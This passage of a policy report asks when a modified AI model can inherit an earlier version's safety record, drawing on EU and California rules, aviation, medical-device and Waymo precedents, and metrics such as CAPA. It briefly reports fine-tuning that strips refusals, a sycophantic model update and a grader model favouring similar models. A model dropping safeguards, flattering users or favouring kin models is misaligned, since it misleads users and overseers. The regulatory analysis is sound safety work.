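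### What a provider can know about downstream use

To apply premise 4, a developer has to know how people used the old model and how they will use the new one. When another company builds a product on the model, the developer can often see which tools that company has connected, because the model needs a description of each tool to use it. If a customer's requests describe a tool for placing trades, the developer can tell that the model might trade, but not whether the tool uses real money or whether a person approves each order. When people download the model and run it themselves, the developer can't see any of this.

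The Code asks companies to be open about this uncertainty. Before putting a model on the market, they must give the EU's AI Office a report describing how people have used the model, how people are expected to use it, and what the company has assumed about the systems it will become part of. According to the European Commission's text, the company may have to update the report if the model gets new tools, if it uses more computing power per answer, or if the way people use it changes materially.

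The deadline for the new assessment depends on who makes the change. A company that adds tools to its own model must finish the assessment before it puts the result on the market. If customers gradually move from chat to agent work, the company has a "reasonable amount of time" for the assessment after it becomes aware of the shift. In the example above, the risk could rise 18-fold before that period began.

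### One record or many

One response is to keep a separate safety record for each combination of use, tool set and user group, and to judge each deployment only by the matching record. Cartagena and Teixeira's results show why this is attractive. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden tool calls in 98 percent of runs in human resources but only 49 percent in software infrastructure. Its average over all six fields was 80 percent. An infrastructure company that relied on the average would expect forbidden calls in 20 percent of its runs but get them in 51 percent.

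But each record then covers fewer conversations, as with Venn's narrow classes. Ten uses, ten tool sets and ten user groups make 1,000 combinations. If version A's billion conversations were spread evenly over them, each combination would have a million, and the upper limit on its rate of harm would be 3 in a million, a thousand times the limit for the whole record.

That loss is smaller than it seems, because the combined record never supported the tighter limit for any one combination. A rate of up to 3 harms per billion conversations could be consistent with the clean year, and all of that risk could come from a single combination with a million conversations. The tighter limit applies to each combination only if they are all about equally risky, an assumption that splitting the record makes visible.

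However, splitting can make some combinations look safer than they are by chance. Suppose each of the 1,000 combinations has a million conversations and a true rate of one harm per million. About 370 would show no harm, and a developer could present those as the safe ones. To prevent this, the developer would have to define the combinations before looking at the results.

It makes more sense to combine records where there is reason to think the risk is the same, and to separate them where there is evidence that it isn't. Translation into French and German can probably share a record, but chat and agent work should have separate records, as should use with and without a filter. A developer can also use one record to inform another without merging them. Human resources and law were the two safest fields for all six models that Cartagena and Teixeira tested, so a developer with little data on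 a new model could reasonably expect the same pattern, though not the same rates.

A developer can test whether two uses are similar enough to share a safety record by giving the model matching requests in both, as Rodríguez and colleagues did. It should decide in advance how large a difference it will ignore, as Gringras did. Such tests can reveal large differences but can't rule out small ones that matter. A margin of 2 percentage points is sensible for a test of bias, but a difference of that size in the rate of serious harm would mean 20 million extra harms in a billion sessions.

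The combination of a model and a new tool has no safety record. To show that it causes harm in fewer than one in a million sessions, a developer would need about three million sessions without harm. A trial limited to 10,000 sessions a day would take 300 days to reach that number.

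## How other industries credit past service

Engineers and regulators in older industries have set conditions under which experience with an earlier product can replace part of the trial of a new one. In civil aviation, a company can offer the "product service history" of existing software in place of some of the usual evidence. In industrial control, engineers can use a component that is "proven in use" under the standard IEC 61508. In the United States, the 510(k) route lets a company sell a medical device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, takes a newer approach and pools the crash record of many software releases.

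| Condition | Airborne software | Industrial control | 510(k) devices | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same product | Known versions, with an analysis of every change | One specific configuration | Same technology, or differences that raise no different safety questions | No; the record pools releases |
| Same use | Similar operation and computer hardware | Same conditions, or analysis and tests of any difference | Same intended use | Comparison with human drivers in the same cities |
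| Error reporting | Problem reports for each version | Formal collection of failure data | Reports of deaths and serious injuries after sale | Crash reports to the US road safety regulator |
| Length of service | Agreed with the regulator | Depends on the safety level | No minimum | No minimum |
| Control of changes | Uncontrolled changes can invalidate the record | Revision history | New clearance if a change could significantly affect safety | Company's own checks before each release |

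### Service history in aviation

Aircraft software normally has to meet the objectives in a guidance document called DO-178C. *Software Service History Handbook* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002), researched for the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), examined how a company could use past service to meet some of the objectives in the previous edition, DO-178B. That edition had 66 objectives for the most critical software, and about 60 percent of them concerned verification, which means checking that the software does what it should. Past use can support those objectives because it is a kind of test. But it is weak evidence of how carefully the developers planned and designed the software, so the company needs other evidence for that.

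DO-178B defined service history as a continuous period in which software runs in a known environment while someone records its failures. The period had to be continuous so that a company couldn't leave out times when the software worked badly or sat idle.

Much of the handbook concerns which experience counts. If 10,000 copies of a program are in use but only ten run in conditions like the proposed ones, the error rate should be based on those ten. Flight hours are a poor measure for a function that runs only during landing. The handbook's worksheets also cover whether the company chose an acceptable error rate before looking at the data, and whether problems that were harmless in the old setting could be dangerous in the new one. For example, a wrong file name in an answer from version A is a nuisance, but version B could act on the same mistake and delete a customer's files.

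DO-178B did not settle whether the service period should start over after a major change. Ferrell and Ferrell note that several methods of estimating reliability do start it over, because the earlier record is for a different version of the software. A companion report from the FAA adds that a company that did not control its software versions can't match problems to versions and has no basis for calculating an error rate.

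These conditions are hard to meet. *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016) turned them into decision diagrams for the FAA and found that most paths ended with the company discarding its service history. At the time, certification projects considered such evidence only for electronic hardware at the second-lowest of five levels of criticality, and not for software at all.

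Some European rules specify how much experience is enough. Mutuel and colleagues cite guidance for ready-made electronic hardware in the most critical aircraft functions. A component qualifies with two years of use and more than a million hours in aircraft or other safety-critical equipment. It also qualifies with 100,000 such hours plus 10 million hours in other uses, such as banking or telecommunications. The less relevant hours therefore count for about an eleventh as much. A developer could apply a similar discount to version A's conversations when assessing version B, but would need evidence for the rate it chose.

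A European standard for air traffic software requires a year (8,760 hours) without failure at the second-highest level of criticality, and six months at the next level down. By the rule of three, a year without failure shows only that the software fails less often than about once every 2,900 hours. The standard does not allow service experience as an alternative at the highest level.

### Ariane 5 and a change of conditions

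On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 destroyed itself about 40 seconds into its first flight. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. One function aligned the rocket's motion sensors before launch but kept running after lift-off to suit a launch sequence that Ariane 5 did not use.

The official inquiry, led by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to that function. It converted a value related to horizontal speed into a format that could not hold numbers above 32,767. Ariane 4 never gained enough horizontal speed early in its flight to exceed this limit, but Ariane 5 did. The conversion failed on both the backup and main guidance computers, which ran the same software, and both shut down. The rocket then steered on meaningless data until it was flying at more than 20 degrees to the oncoming air, and the boosters began to tear away.

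A hundred more successful Ariane 4 flights would not have exposed this fault, because none of them could have produced the value that triggered it. Ferrell and Ferrell think a study of how Ariane 5 would fly could have found the fault before launch. Comparing Ariane 5's flight conditions with Ariane 4's was therefore more important than adding to Ariane 4's record.

Some changes of use are harder to recognise. Ferrell and Ferrell contrast Ariane 5 with the Patriot, an American air defence system. The Patriot's designers expected it to shoot down aircraft and run for hours at a time. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army used it against missiles and left it on for days, while a small error in its clock kept growing. At Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The software had not changed, but its record in short sessions was a poor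 guide to how it would perform in long ones.

### Therac-25 and missing protections

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the company had reused software from earlier machines, including the Therac-20. The Therac-20 also had independent hardware that blocked the beam if the machine was in an unsafe state. The company left much of this hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software instead.

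One of the Therac-25's faults appeared when an operator made a mistake in the treatment settings and corrected it within about eight seconds. The screen showed the corrected settings, but the machine could fire a high-powered beam without the parts in place that should have spread or weakened it. After the accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago found the same fault in the Therac-20. Students there had sometimes blown the Therac-20's fuses by entering unusual settings, but the hardware stopped the beam, so nobody was hurt.

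The Therac-20's clean record therefore reflected its software and hardware together. One of Ferrell and Ferrell's worksheet questions is how much of the credit should go to the software and how much to the protections around it. The blown fuses were the best available evidence on that question, but they looked like a maintenance problem. An AI developer that removes an output filter because version A never caused harm could make the same mistake, crediting the model for safety that the filter provided.

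The company's safety analysis made the problem worse. In it, the company estimated a 1 in 100 billion chance that the computer would select the wrong beam energy, but Leveson and Turner found no justification for that figure.

### Proven in use

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when it overheats. It defines four safety integrity levels. For a system in continuous operation, level 1 requires less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and level 4 less than one in 100 million.

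Engineers can use a component that was not developed to the standard if they can show it is proven in use. exida's *Proven in Use* lists the evidence they need: enough operating hours, a revision history, a fault-reporting system and field failure data. The 61508 Association's *Proven in Use* (2023) calls the requirements very demanding and says that the company using the component needs a formal system for gathering reliability data. That company remains responsible even if it hands the assessment to a supplier. Under such a rule, a hospital that built a product on version A could not rely only on the developer's record of a billion conversations.

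If the new conditions of use differ at all from the old ones, engineers must show by analysis and testing that hidden design faults are unlikely enough for the required safety level. Omron's *Can an E/E/PE safety-related system contain hardware and/or software that was not* also restricts credit to the functions and interfaces that meet the requirements. A temperature sensor's record might therefore cover its readings but not an alarm function that nobody had used.

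A popular AI model could accumulate enough hours of use. By the rule of three, showing level 3 with 95 percent confidence takes about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, and level 4 takes about 300 million. Version A's year of service, about 100 million hours, would be enough for level 3. But the standard's other conditions would still apply, and small differences in use can matter a lot because software can behave very differently on two nearly identical inputs.

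The number of operating hours required is also an obstacle for most industrial software. Peter Bernard Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, wrote in 2013 that many of the people maintaining IEC 61508 found its criteria for software unsatisfactory. He reported a general feeling that the statistical approach was impractical because it needed an overwhelming amount of data (quoted in a reply by Martyn, *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, 2013).

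Mutuel and colleagues explain that, under European railway rules, engineers can derive safety requirements for a new system from a "reference system" already in use. The two systems must have similar functions, interfaces and operating conditions. The reference system must also be acceptably safe, and the country introducing the new system must still accept the reference system. These last two conditions amount to premise 5, that the risk of the old system was acceptable. According to British guidance, past service alone is unlikely to justify a technical change to a system that must almost never fail.

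### Substantial equivalence and the hip implant

The 510(k) route has no such condition. A company applies to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by comparing its device with a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. Both must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the company must show that the differences do not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness, and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. But the predicate does not need a minimum period of service or a good safety record. A company can even cite a device that its manufacturer has voluntarily recalled.

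*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) examines DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. The FDA cleared it without a clinical study, based on its similarity to earlier devices. The paper traces those devices, and the ones they were compared to in turn, and finds 95 going back more than five decades. Some of the earliest were metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because too many patients needed repeat surgery.

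DePuy recalled the ASR XL hip implant and a related implant in 2010, after about 93,000 patients worldwide had received one or the other. British data indicated that about one in eight patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years. Each comparison with an earlier implant may have looked reasonable, but small differences can add up to a large one. Nobody had to show that the earlier implants worked well, so the ASR XL's similarity to them did not give it credit for a proven record.

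Defenders of the 510(k) route reply that a few bad devices don't represent thousands of clearances. Ralph Hall, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, examined class I recalls, the most serious kind, from 2005 to 2009 and found that more than 99.5 percent of 510(k) submissions had not led to one. The route also lets companies sell small improvements without repeating expensive trials, and the FDA can ask for clinical data when a comparison is not enough.

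Critics have used recalls from the same years to argue the opposite. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, found that 71 percent of the devices in 113 high-risk recalls had come through the 510(k) route. Both findings can be true, because most devices the FDA reviews take that route. Hall's figure is better evidence of the failure rate, and it suggests that comparison works reasonably well for ordinary devices. But a recall happens only after someone notices a problem, and faults in an implant can take years to appear. A regulator also can't learn much from an average over all devices about the few that could do the most harm.

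### Approving changes in advance

AI-enabled devices are awkward for the 510(k) route because a company may want to retrain one several times a year, and each retraining could require a new clearance. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

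- a description of the specific changes the company intends to make;
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests each new version must pass and the way updates will reach users;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together.

Suppose a company sells software that detects signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from a new brand of scanner, as long as the new version finds at least 95 percent of the strokes in a test set and raises no more false alarms than before. To make the software detect tumours as well, the company will generally need a new application, because that is a new intended use.

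Under such a plan, the FDA approves a test in advance and each retrained version has to pass it, so the plan does not assume that the new version is as safe as the original. Its weakness is that the test must cover everything the retraining might damage. This is feasible for software with one task and a known right answer for each test scan, but even then a company could overlook a group of patients for whom the new version works worse.

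Congress also guarded against long chains of comparison. If another company cites the stroke software as a predicate, it must compare its device with the version the FDA reviewed, not with one the first company later changed under its plan.

### Pooling miles across software releases

Waymo updates its software too often for any one release to build up a long record, so it combines the records of successive releases. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers all the miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver up to January 2025. The researchers, most of them from Waymo, found that, compared with human drivers in the same cities, the cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 percent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. Because such serious crashes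 are rare, the 95 percent confidence interval for the second figure is wide, from 39 to 99 percent.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars, taken together, injured fewer people over those miles than human drivers would have. It provides much less evidence about deaths, because at the death rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had only about 0.6 fatal accidents over the same distance.

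The result also does not show that every release was equally safe. Suppose 50 releases each drove a million miles. If 49 had one injury crash each and the last had three, the last release's crash rate would be triple that of the others, but the pooled rate would be only 4 percent higher than if it had matched them. Three crashes could also be bad luck, so Waymo could not tell from the crash record alone whether the last release was worse. The pooled record is better evidence about Waymo's process of building, testing and correcting its software than about any single release. It supports the next release only if that process stays as good and the next change is similar to earlier ones.

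Cars with a good crash record can also have a fault that has not yet caused a crash. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because the cars could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off.

Pooling safety records across releases suits driverless cars better than general-purpose AI models. Every release of the driving software does the same job, serious crashes are hard to miss, and the cars' record can be compared with that of human drivers. When Waymo starts driving in a new city or on faster roads, it can identify the new miles and count them separately. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know when users find a new use for the latest version.

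### Which conditions a general-purpose model can meet

An AI developer can meet the conditions on version control at least as well as an aircraft supplier can. It can keep every set of weights and record which version, system prompt, tools and filters were in use for each conversation on its own servers. It can also keep version A available, unchanged, while it tests version B. A popular model gets enough use within weeks to reveal common harms, though not catastrophes that might happen once in decades.

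Error reporting is only partly possible. The developer can count blocked tool calls on its own servers, much like counting blown fuses, but it has no equivalent of the police report that follows a serious car crash.

A model is the same product only while its weights stay the same. Aircraft engineers who change a program can often trace which functions the change affects and retest those. Further training can alter millions of weights at once, and developers have no reliable way to list the behaviours that depend on them. They therefore can't credit the new version with the old version's record the way engineers might for a lightly corrected aircraft program.

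Sameness of use is the hardest condition for a general-purpose model to meet, because the model is sold for almost any use. If its intended use were defined as "answering requests and carrying out tasks", nearly every new model would count as equivalent to nearly every old one. A narrow product built on the model could meet most of the conditions. Suppose a company used version A only to sort invoices, with fixed weights and no tools. It could define an error, count the invoices, check a sample by hand and write a plan for testing each new version before switching to it. The developer of version B could do the same for invoices, but that record would not cover the other tasks users might give the model.

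## When regulators treat a changed model as the same model

The developer of a general-purpose model may retrain it every few months, whereas a company that uses a model only to sort invoices can leave its weights unchanged for years. Regulators therefore need a rule for when a changed general-purpose model counts as a new one.

Such a rule determines who has legal duties, for which model and from what date, but not whether version B resembles version A in whatever drives a risk, which is the subject of premise 3. If the developer's further training made version B stop refusing requests for malware, EU law would still treat the two versions as one model, but version A's record would be poor evidence of how often version B helps with an attack. If the developer instead repeated its whole pre-training run on the same data, EU law would treat the result as a new model, even if it behaved almost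 exactly like the old one.

### One pre-training run, one model

The EU's AI Act places duties on a model's provider, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market. The European Commission interprets those duties in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which date the start of a model's lifecycle to the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities. Everything the provider does to the model after that, before or after release, counts as work on the same model. Versions A and B share a pre-training run, so they are one model under this rule.

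The Commission's reason is practical. Developers compress models, merge the weights of several models and train small models to imitate large ones, and these steps overlap so much that it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. If every retraining counted as a new model, a developer that updated its model weekly could have to give regulators 52 sets of documents a year.

When regulators treat version B as the same model as version A, the provider updates the existing file instead of opening a new one, but the assessment of version A does not cover version B. The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its lifecycle, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions.

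The rule may have a larger effect on deadlines. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) suggests a provider could argue that an old model keeps this deadline even if the provider modifies it after August 2025. A heavily retrained model could then get a grace period meant for a version no longer in use. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

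The EU's AI Office had first proposed a stricter rule. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) distinguished "distinct models" from "model versions". Every new pre-training run would have produced a distinct model. Later training by the provider would also have produced one if it used more than a set amount of computing, which was about 3 × 10²¹ operations for the duties that apply to all general-purpose models and about 3 × 10²⁴ for the extra duties on models with systemic risk. The provider would have had to assess each distinct model separately.

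The AI Office warned that this part of the proposal was especially likely to change, and the final guidelines apply a computing threshold only when someone other than the provider changes the model. If a provider used 10²⁵ operations to train version A further into version B, the proposal would have counted B as a distinct model, but the final guidelines count it as the same model. Even the proposal would have treated a light update as the same model if the update weakened refusals.

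### When an update needs a new assessment

Under Measure 7.6 of the EU's Code of Practice, companies that sign the Code must update the report they gave the AI Office when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the model's risks. Such grounds can include further post-training, new tools, or a serious incident involving a similar model. If a company retrains the model or adds tools, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before the changed model reaches the market. The report must include a log of what changed and why.

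This is much closer to the evidential question than the lifecycle rule is, because the duty depends on what has changed in the model or its use, regardless of how much computing the change took. For version B, the developer could not rely on the shared pre-training run alone and would have to consider both the further training and the new tools.

The weakness is that a company has to look for a material change only if it already suspects one. A company in OpenAI's position before the sycophantic GPT-4o update could honestly conclude that it had no grounds for a new assessment. The Code partly addresses this by requiring a company to send an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. The company can skip the report if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not materially changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if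 the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model for every systemic risk.

California leaves more of the judgement to developers. Its law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define that phrase, but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough. A developer can therefore choose a test based on behaviour, which may suit its models better than a threshold in a statute, but it also has the most to gain from defining the phrase narrowly.

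California's SB 53 does use the amount of computing to decide which models it covers. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those the developer later uses for fine-tuning and other material modifications. If a developer used 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train version A and another 2 × 10²⁵ to turn it into version B, only version B would be a frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows SB 53 after amendments in 2026.

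### Changes made by other companies

The EU applies a different test to downstream modifiers, the companies that change someone else's model. In principle, a modifier becomes the provider of the changed model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's working criterion is whether the change used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. A modifier that does not know how much computing the original took, and cannot estimate it, uses a substitute figure.

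| What the modifier knows | The modifier becomes a provider above |
|---|---|
| The original model's training compute | One third of that compute |
| Only that the original has systemic risk | One third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations |
| Only that the original is a general-purpose model without systemic risk | One third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations |

The consultation paper had set a much lower threshold for ordinary models. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* puts it at about 3 × 10²¹ operations, whatever the size of the original. The Commission argues for a relative threshold because training on a given amount of data takes more computing in a larger model. With a fixed threshold, the same change could make someone a provider if they started from a large model but not a small one.

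The substitute thresholds can produce odd results. Suppose a company spends 10²⁵ operations modifying a systemic-risk model that took 10²⁶ to train. If the company knows the original figure, its threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁵, so it does not become a provider. If it cannot find out the figure, its threshold is ten times lower, so it becomes one.

Few modifications come close to these figures. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, a fine-tune of 10²⁰ operations is more than 300,000 times below the threshold, whatever it does to the model's behaviour. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or piece of a word, in the data, so a fine-tune of that size could train a model with 100 billion weights on about 170 million tokens. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, ten examples were enough to break a model's refusals. If each example had 200 tokens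 and the model went through them ten times, fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights would take about 10¹⁶ operations, roughly three billion times below the threshold.

The European Commission acknowledges that the amount of computing is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and that few modifications may currently meet the threshold, which it chose mainly for larger, future modifications. The threshold is easy to check, and it spares thousands of small companies from duties designed for the largest developers. The Commission presents this in its FAQ as support for innovation and says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

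That may be a sensible way to allocate paperwork, but staying below the threshold is not evidence that a modified model is still safe. The guidelines call the threshold "indicative" and allow for case-by-case assessment, so the Commission could still decide that a fine-tune below it had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. A company that removes a model's refusals therefore has little reason to expect a provider's duties, though it can't rule them out.

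The duties also depend on whether the model has systemic risk. A modifier that becomes the provider of a general-purpose model without systemic risk only has to document its own changes and new training data. If the original has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce those risks. The Commission's reason is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee what such a large modification would do. The effects of small modifications can be just as hard to foresee, but the guidelines leave them to the original provider's risk assessment.

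### Measuring how far behaviour has moved

A regulator could instead directly assess how much the model's behaviour has changed. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) examined ways to do this for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. They argue that there is no objective point at which a modified model becomes a new one, so any threshold is a policy choice. They do not propose a threshold, and they ran no experiments of their own.

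The measure they prefer compares capability profiles. An evaluator tests each version on tasks of increasing difficulty and gives it a level in each of four cognitive domains. The distance between the versions is the sum of the differences:

distance = |*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + |*a*₃ − *b*₃| + |*a*₄ − *b*₄|

Suppose version A is at level 4 in all four domains. If version B reaches level 6 in one domain and stays the same in the others, the distance is 2. If B instead improves by half a level in every domain, the distance is also 2. Using only the largest difference would give 2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

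Pacchiardi and colleagues chose the sum because it counts every domain and successive changes add up as long as they don't reverse one another. Ten updates that each raise one ability by 0.2 would put the last version at a distance of 2 from the original. A regulator with a threshold of 1 would catch this if it compared each update with the original, but not if it compared each update only with the previous one.

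A capability profile measures what a model can do, not what it tends to do. A version that stopped refusing harmful requests but kept all its abilities would be at distance zero from the original. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest adding a profile of the model's propensities, but they leave the details to future work. For premise 3, the propensity profile often matters more, because further training can change a model's restraint much more than its knowledge.

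Another measure compares the two versions' answers question by question. Goel and colleagues developed a score for this called CAPA, which corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

To calculate the observed agreement on multiple-choice questions, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities the two versions give each option, adds up the products for each question, and averages these sums over all the questions. If both versions always put all their probability on one option, the observed agreement is the share of questions they answer the same way. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach. A CAPA score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

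Suppose both versions are certain of every answer and get 80 percent of four-option questions right. Two unrelated models with that accuracy would both be right 64 percent of the time and choose the same wrong option about 1.3 percent of the time, so the expected agreement is 65.3 percent. If the two versions give the same answer to 90 percent of the questions, CAPA is 0.71. If they never get the same question wrong, they agree on only 60 percent and CAPA is −0.15. The two versions could have identical capability profiles in either case, since each still gets 80 percent right.

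A new version's answers can also mostly match the old version's even though its capability profile has improved greatly. This may happen if version B answers every easy question exactly as version A does but has learned to solve much harder ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore treat the two measures as largely independent. They prefer capability profiles for deciding whether a general-purpose model is new, because question-by-question comparison depends heavily on which questions the evaluator chooses, and covering everything such a model can do would take an impractical number of questions.

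That dependence can be an advantage for judging a safety record, because an evaluator concerned about one risk could choose questions about that risk alone. Suppose version A complies with 10 of 1,000 harmful requests, and version B complies with the same 10 and another 20. Harmful answers have tripled, but the versions still agree on 98 percent of the requests. If "refuse" and "comply" are treated as the two options, with "refuse" as the right one, the CAPA score is about 0.49. Its correction for chance makes the change easier to see than it is in the raw percentage.

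But the score would be the same if version A had complied with 30 requests and version B with 10. CAPA and the distance between capability profiles both measure how much two versions differ, not which is more dangerous. A regulator that used either measure to trigger a fresh assessment would catch improvements as well as deteriorations. That is a reasonable way to decide when to look more closely, but someone would still have to find out whether the risk had risen or fallen.

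CAPA works best when the evaluator can see the probability the model assigns to each option, which outsiders often can't. A version for open-ended answers exists, but nobody had tested it when Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote. They cite experiments by Goel and colleagues in which a model that graded other models' answers favoured models similar to itself. This suggests that the score captures something real about behaviour, but it is not evidence that two models with a high score cause harm at similar rates.

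### Cheaper signs of change

Testing every modified model takes work, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also considered proxies for behavioural change. These include the cost of a modification, the computing it used, the amount and variety of its data, and its strength, such as how many weights it altered. None is reliable alone. Some fine-tuning methods use much less computing than others for a similar effect, and removing a skill is much easier than adding one. Developers can also shrink a model by storing its weights with less numerical precision. This can change its behaviour without new data or significant computing, so a threshold based on computing would not detect the change.

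They propose an experiment to find out which proxies work. Researchers would apply one method of modification at different strengths to several models and measure how much each model's capability profile changed. For example, they could store the weights of three language models at 8, 6 and 4 bits and test each version. If the number of bits reliably predicted the change, a regulator could set a minimum number of bits instead of testing every model. But a proxy chosen this way could predict a loss of ability well and still fail to detect a loss of restraint, because the capability profile doesn't measure restraint.

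A more ambitious idea is for a developer to work out before release how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change its model's behaviour, and to allow for that in its first assessment. Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no technique that could do this and doubted that one would appear soon. Without such a technique, a developer can't promise what retraining will do, even if it plans the tests in advance, which makes the FDA's advance approval of changes to medical software hard to copy for general-purpose models.

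Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count prompts, scaffolding or tools as changes to the model, because the weights stay the same. Version A would still count as the same model by their measures if its developer let it act in users' accounts. This answers the legal question consistently, but it does not settle premise 4.

### Testing the original and the modified model

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, the law professor Philipp Hacker and the management scholar Matthias Holweg reject the assumption that training on a small dataset makes only a small difference. But they also think it would be too burdensome to treat every fine-tune as substantial until its maker proved otherwise. They propose keeping the one-third computing threshold and also treating a modifier as a provider if a structured review of what could go wrong reveals major new risks.

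The review would cover even changes that involve no training, such as connecting a model to documents it can search before it answers. Ordinary company files would rarely create a major risk, but the files of a nuclear oversight agency might. Fine-tuning on well-kept industrial data would usually pass, while fine-tuning on hate speech would not. Hacker and Holweg argue that without such a rule, someone could turn a systemic-risk model into a hate bot and nobody would have a duty to assess the result, because the modifier would not be a provider and the original provider might not know about the change.

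This is better than relying on computing alone, but it depends on the reviewer predicting how a change will affect the model. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions, weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. A reviewer who looked through the dataset would have found little to worry about, and only a test of the modified model would have revealed the damage.

Hacker and Holweg do want such tests and would divide them between the companies involved. The original provider would test the base model with standard benchmarks in a general setting and publish the results. The modifier would test the modified model in the setting where people will use it. The original provider would also keep a copy of the base model so that investigators could give both models the same input and compare the outputs if the modified model did something harmful.

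This comparison would be useful for premise 3 because it directly measures a change in the relevant behaviour. If the base model refuses 99 percent of a bank's test frauds and the modified one refuses 80 percent, the bank knows not to rely on the base model's record for fraud. The comparison is less useful for assigning blame. Hacker and Holweg think it reasonable to attribute a harmful answer to the modifier if the base model behaves well under standard test conditions. But fine-tuning may only have made knowledge already in the base model's weights accessible, in which case both companies contributed to the harm.

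### Many small updates

The EU has a separate rule for AI systems in areas it classes as high-risk, such as hiring and medical devices. The provider assesses the system for a stated purpose before release. A later change requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification", meaning that the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, examines how this would work in practice. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported the report's series, but they are not responsible for its contents.

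In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer uses software that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to choose employees for promotion and adds analysis of video interviews, the modification is probably substantial. The case is less clear if the software's supplier replaces the general-purpose model inside it with a newer version and the accuracy changes significantly. The answer may depend on whether the original assessment anticipated the replacement. CERRE points out that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broadly to write that assessment.

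A system's safety record can also lose its value when the system itself hasn't changed. For example, a hospital uses one program to score patients' risk before surgery and another to monitor them afterwards and raise an alarm if they get worse. The alarm is more sensitive for patients with high scores. The supplier then updates the scoring program on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients but changes what a high score means. The unchanged alarm program may now miss patients it would once have caught. Neither program has necessarily had a substantial modification, but the alarm program's record comes from years of use with different inputs.

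This rule is hard to apply to general-purpose systems because nobody has assessed them for one stated purpose, so there is no baseline for measuring a change. For example, a company might give its staff a general assistant that some of them start using to compare job applicants. If the provider then adds planning and tools, the assistant could take on parts of the hiring process without anyone deciding that it should. CERRE asks the AI Office to clarify when such use makes a system high-risk and who is then responsible.

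CERRE also warns against treating every routine update as substantial, since companies might then put off improvements to avoid a new assessment. But many small updates could add up to a large change that no single assessment covered. CERRE therefore suggests that the AI Office consider checking periodically for such cumulative changes, while weighing the extra burden on companies.

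## The EU Code's test for safe reference models

The EU's Code of Practice already spares companies some of the burden that concerns CERRE. Under Appendix 2 of its Safety and Security chapter, a company can skip certain checks on a "similarly safe or safer model", meaning a new model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model".

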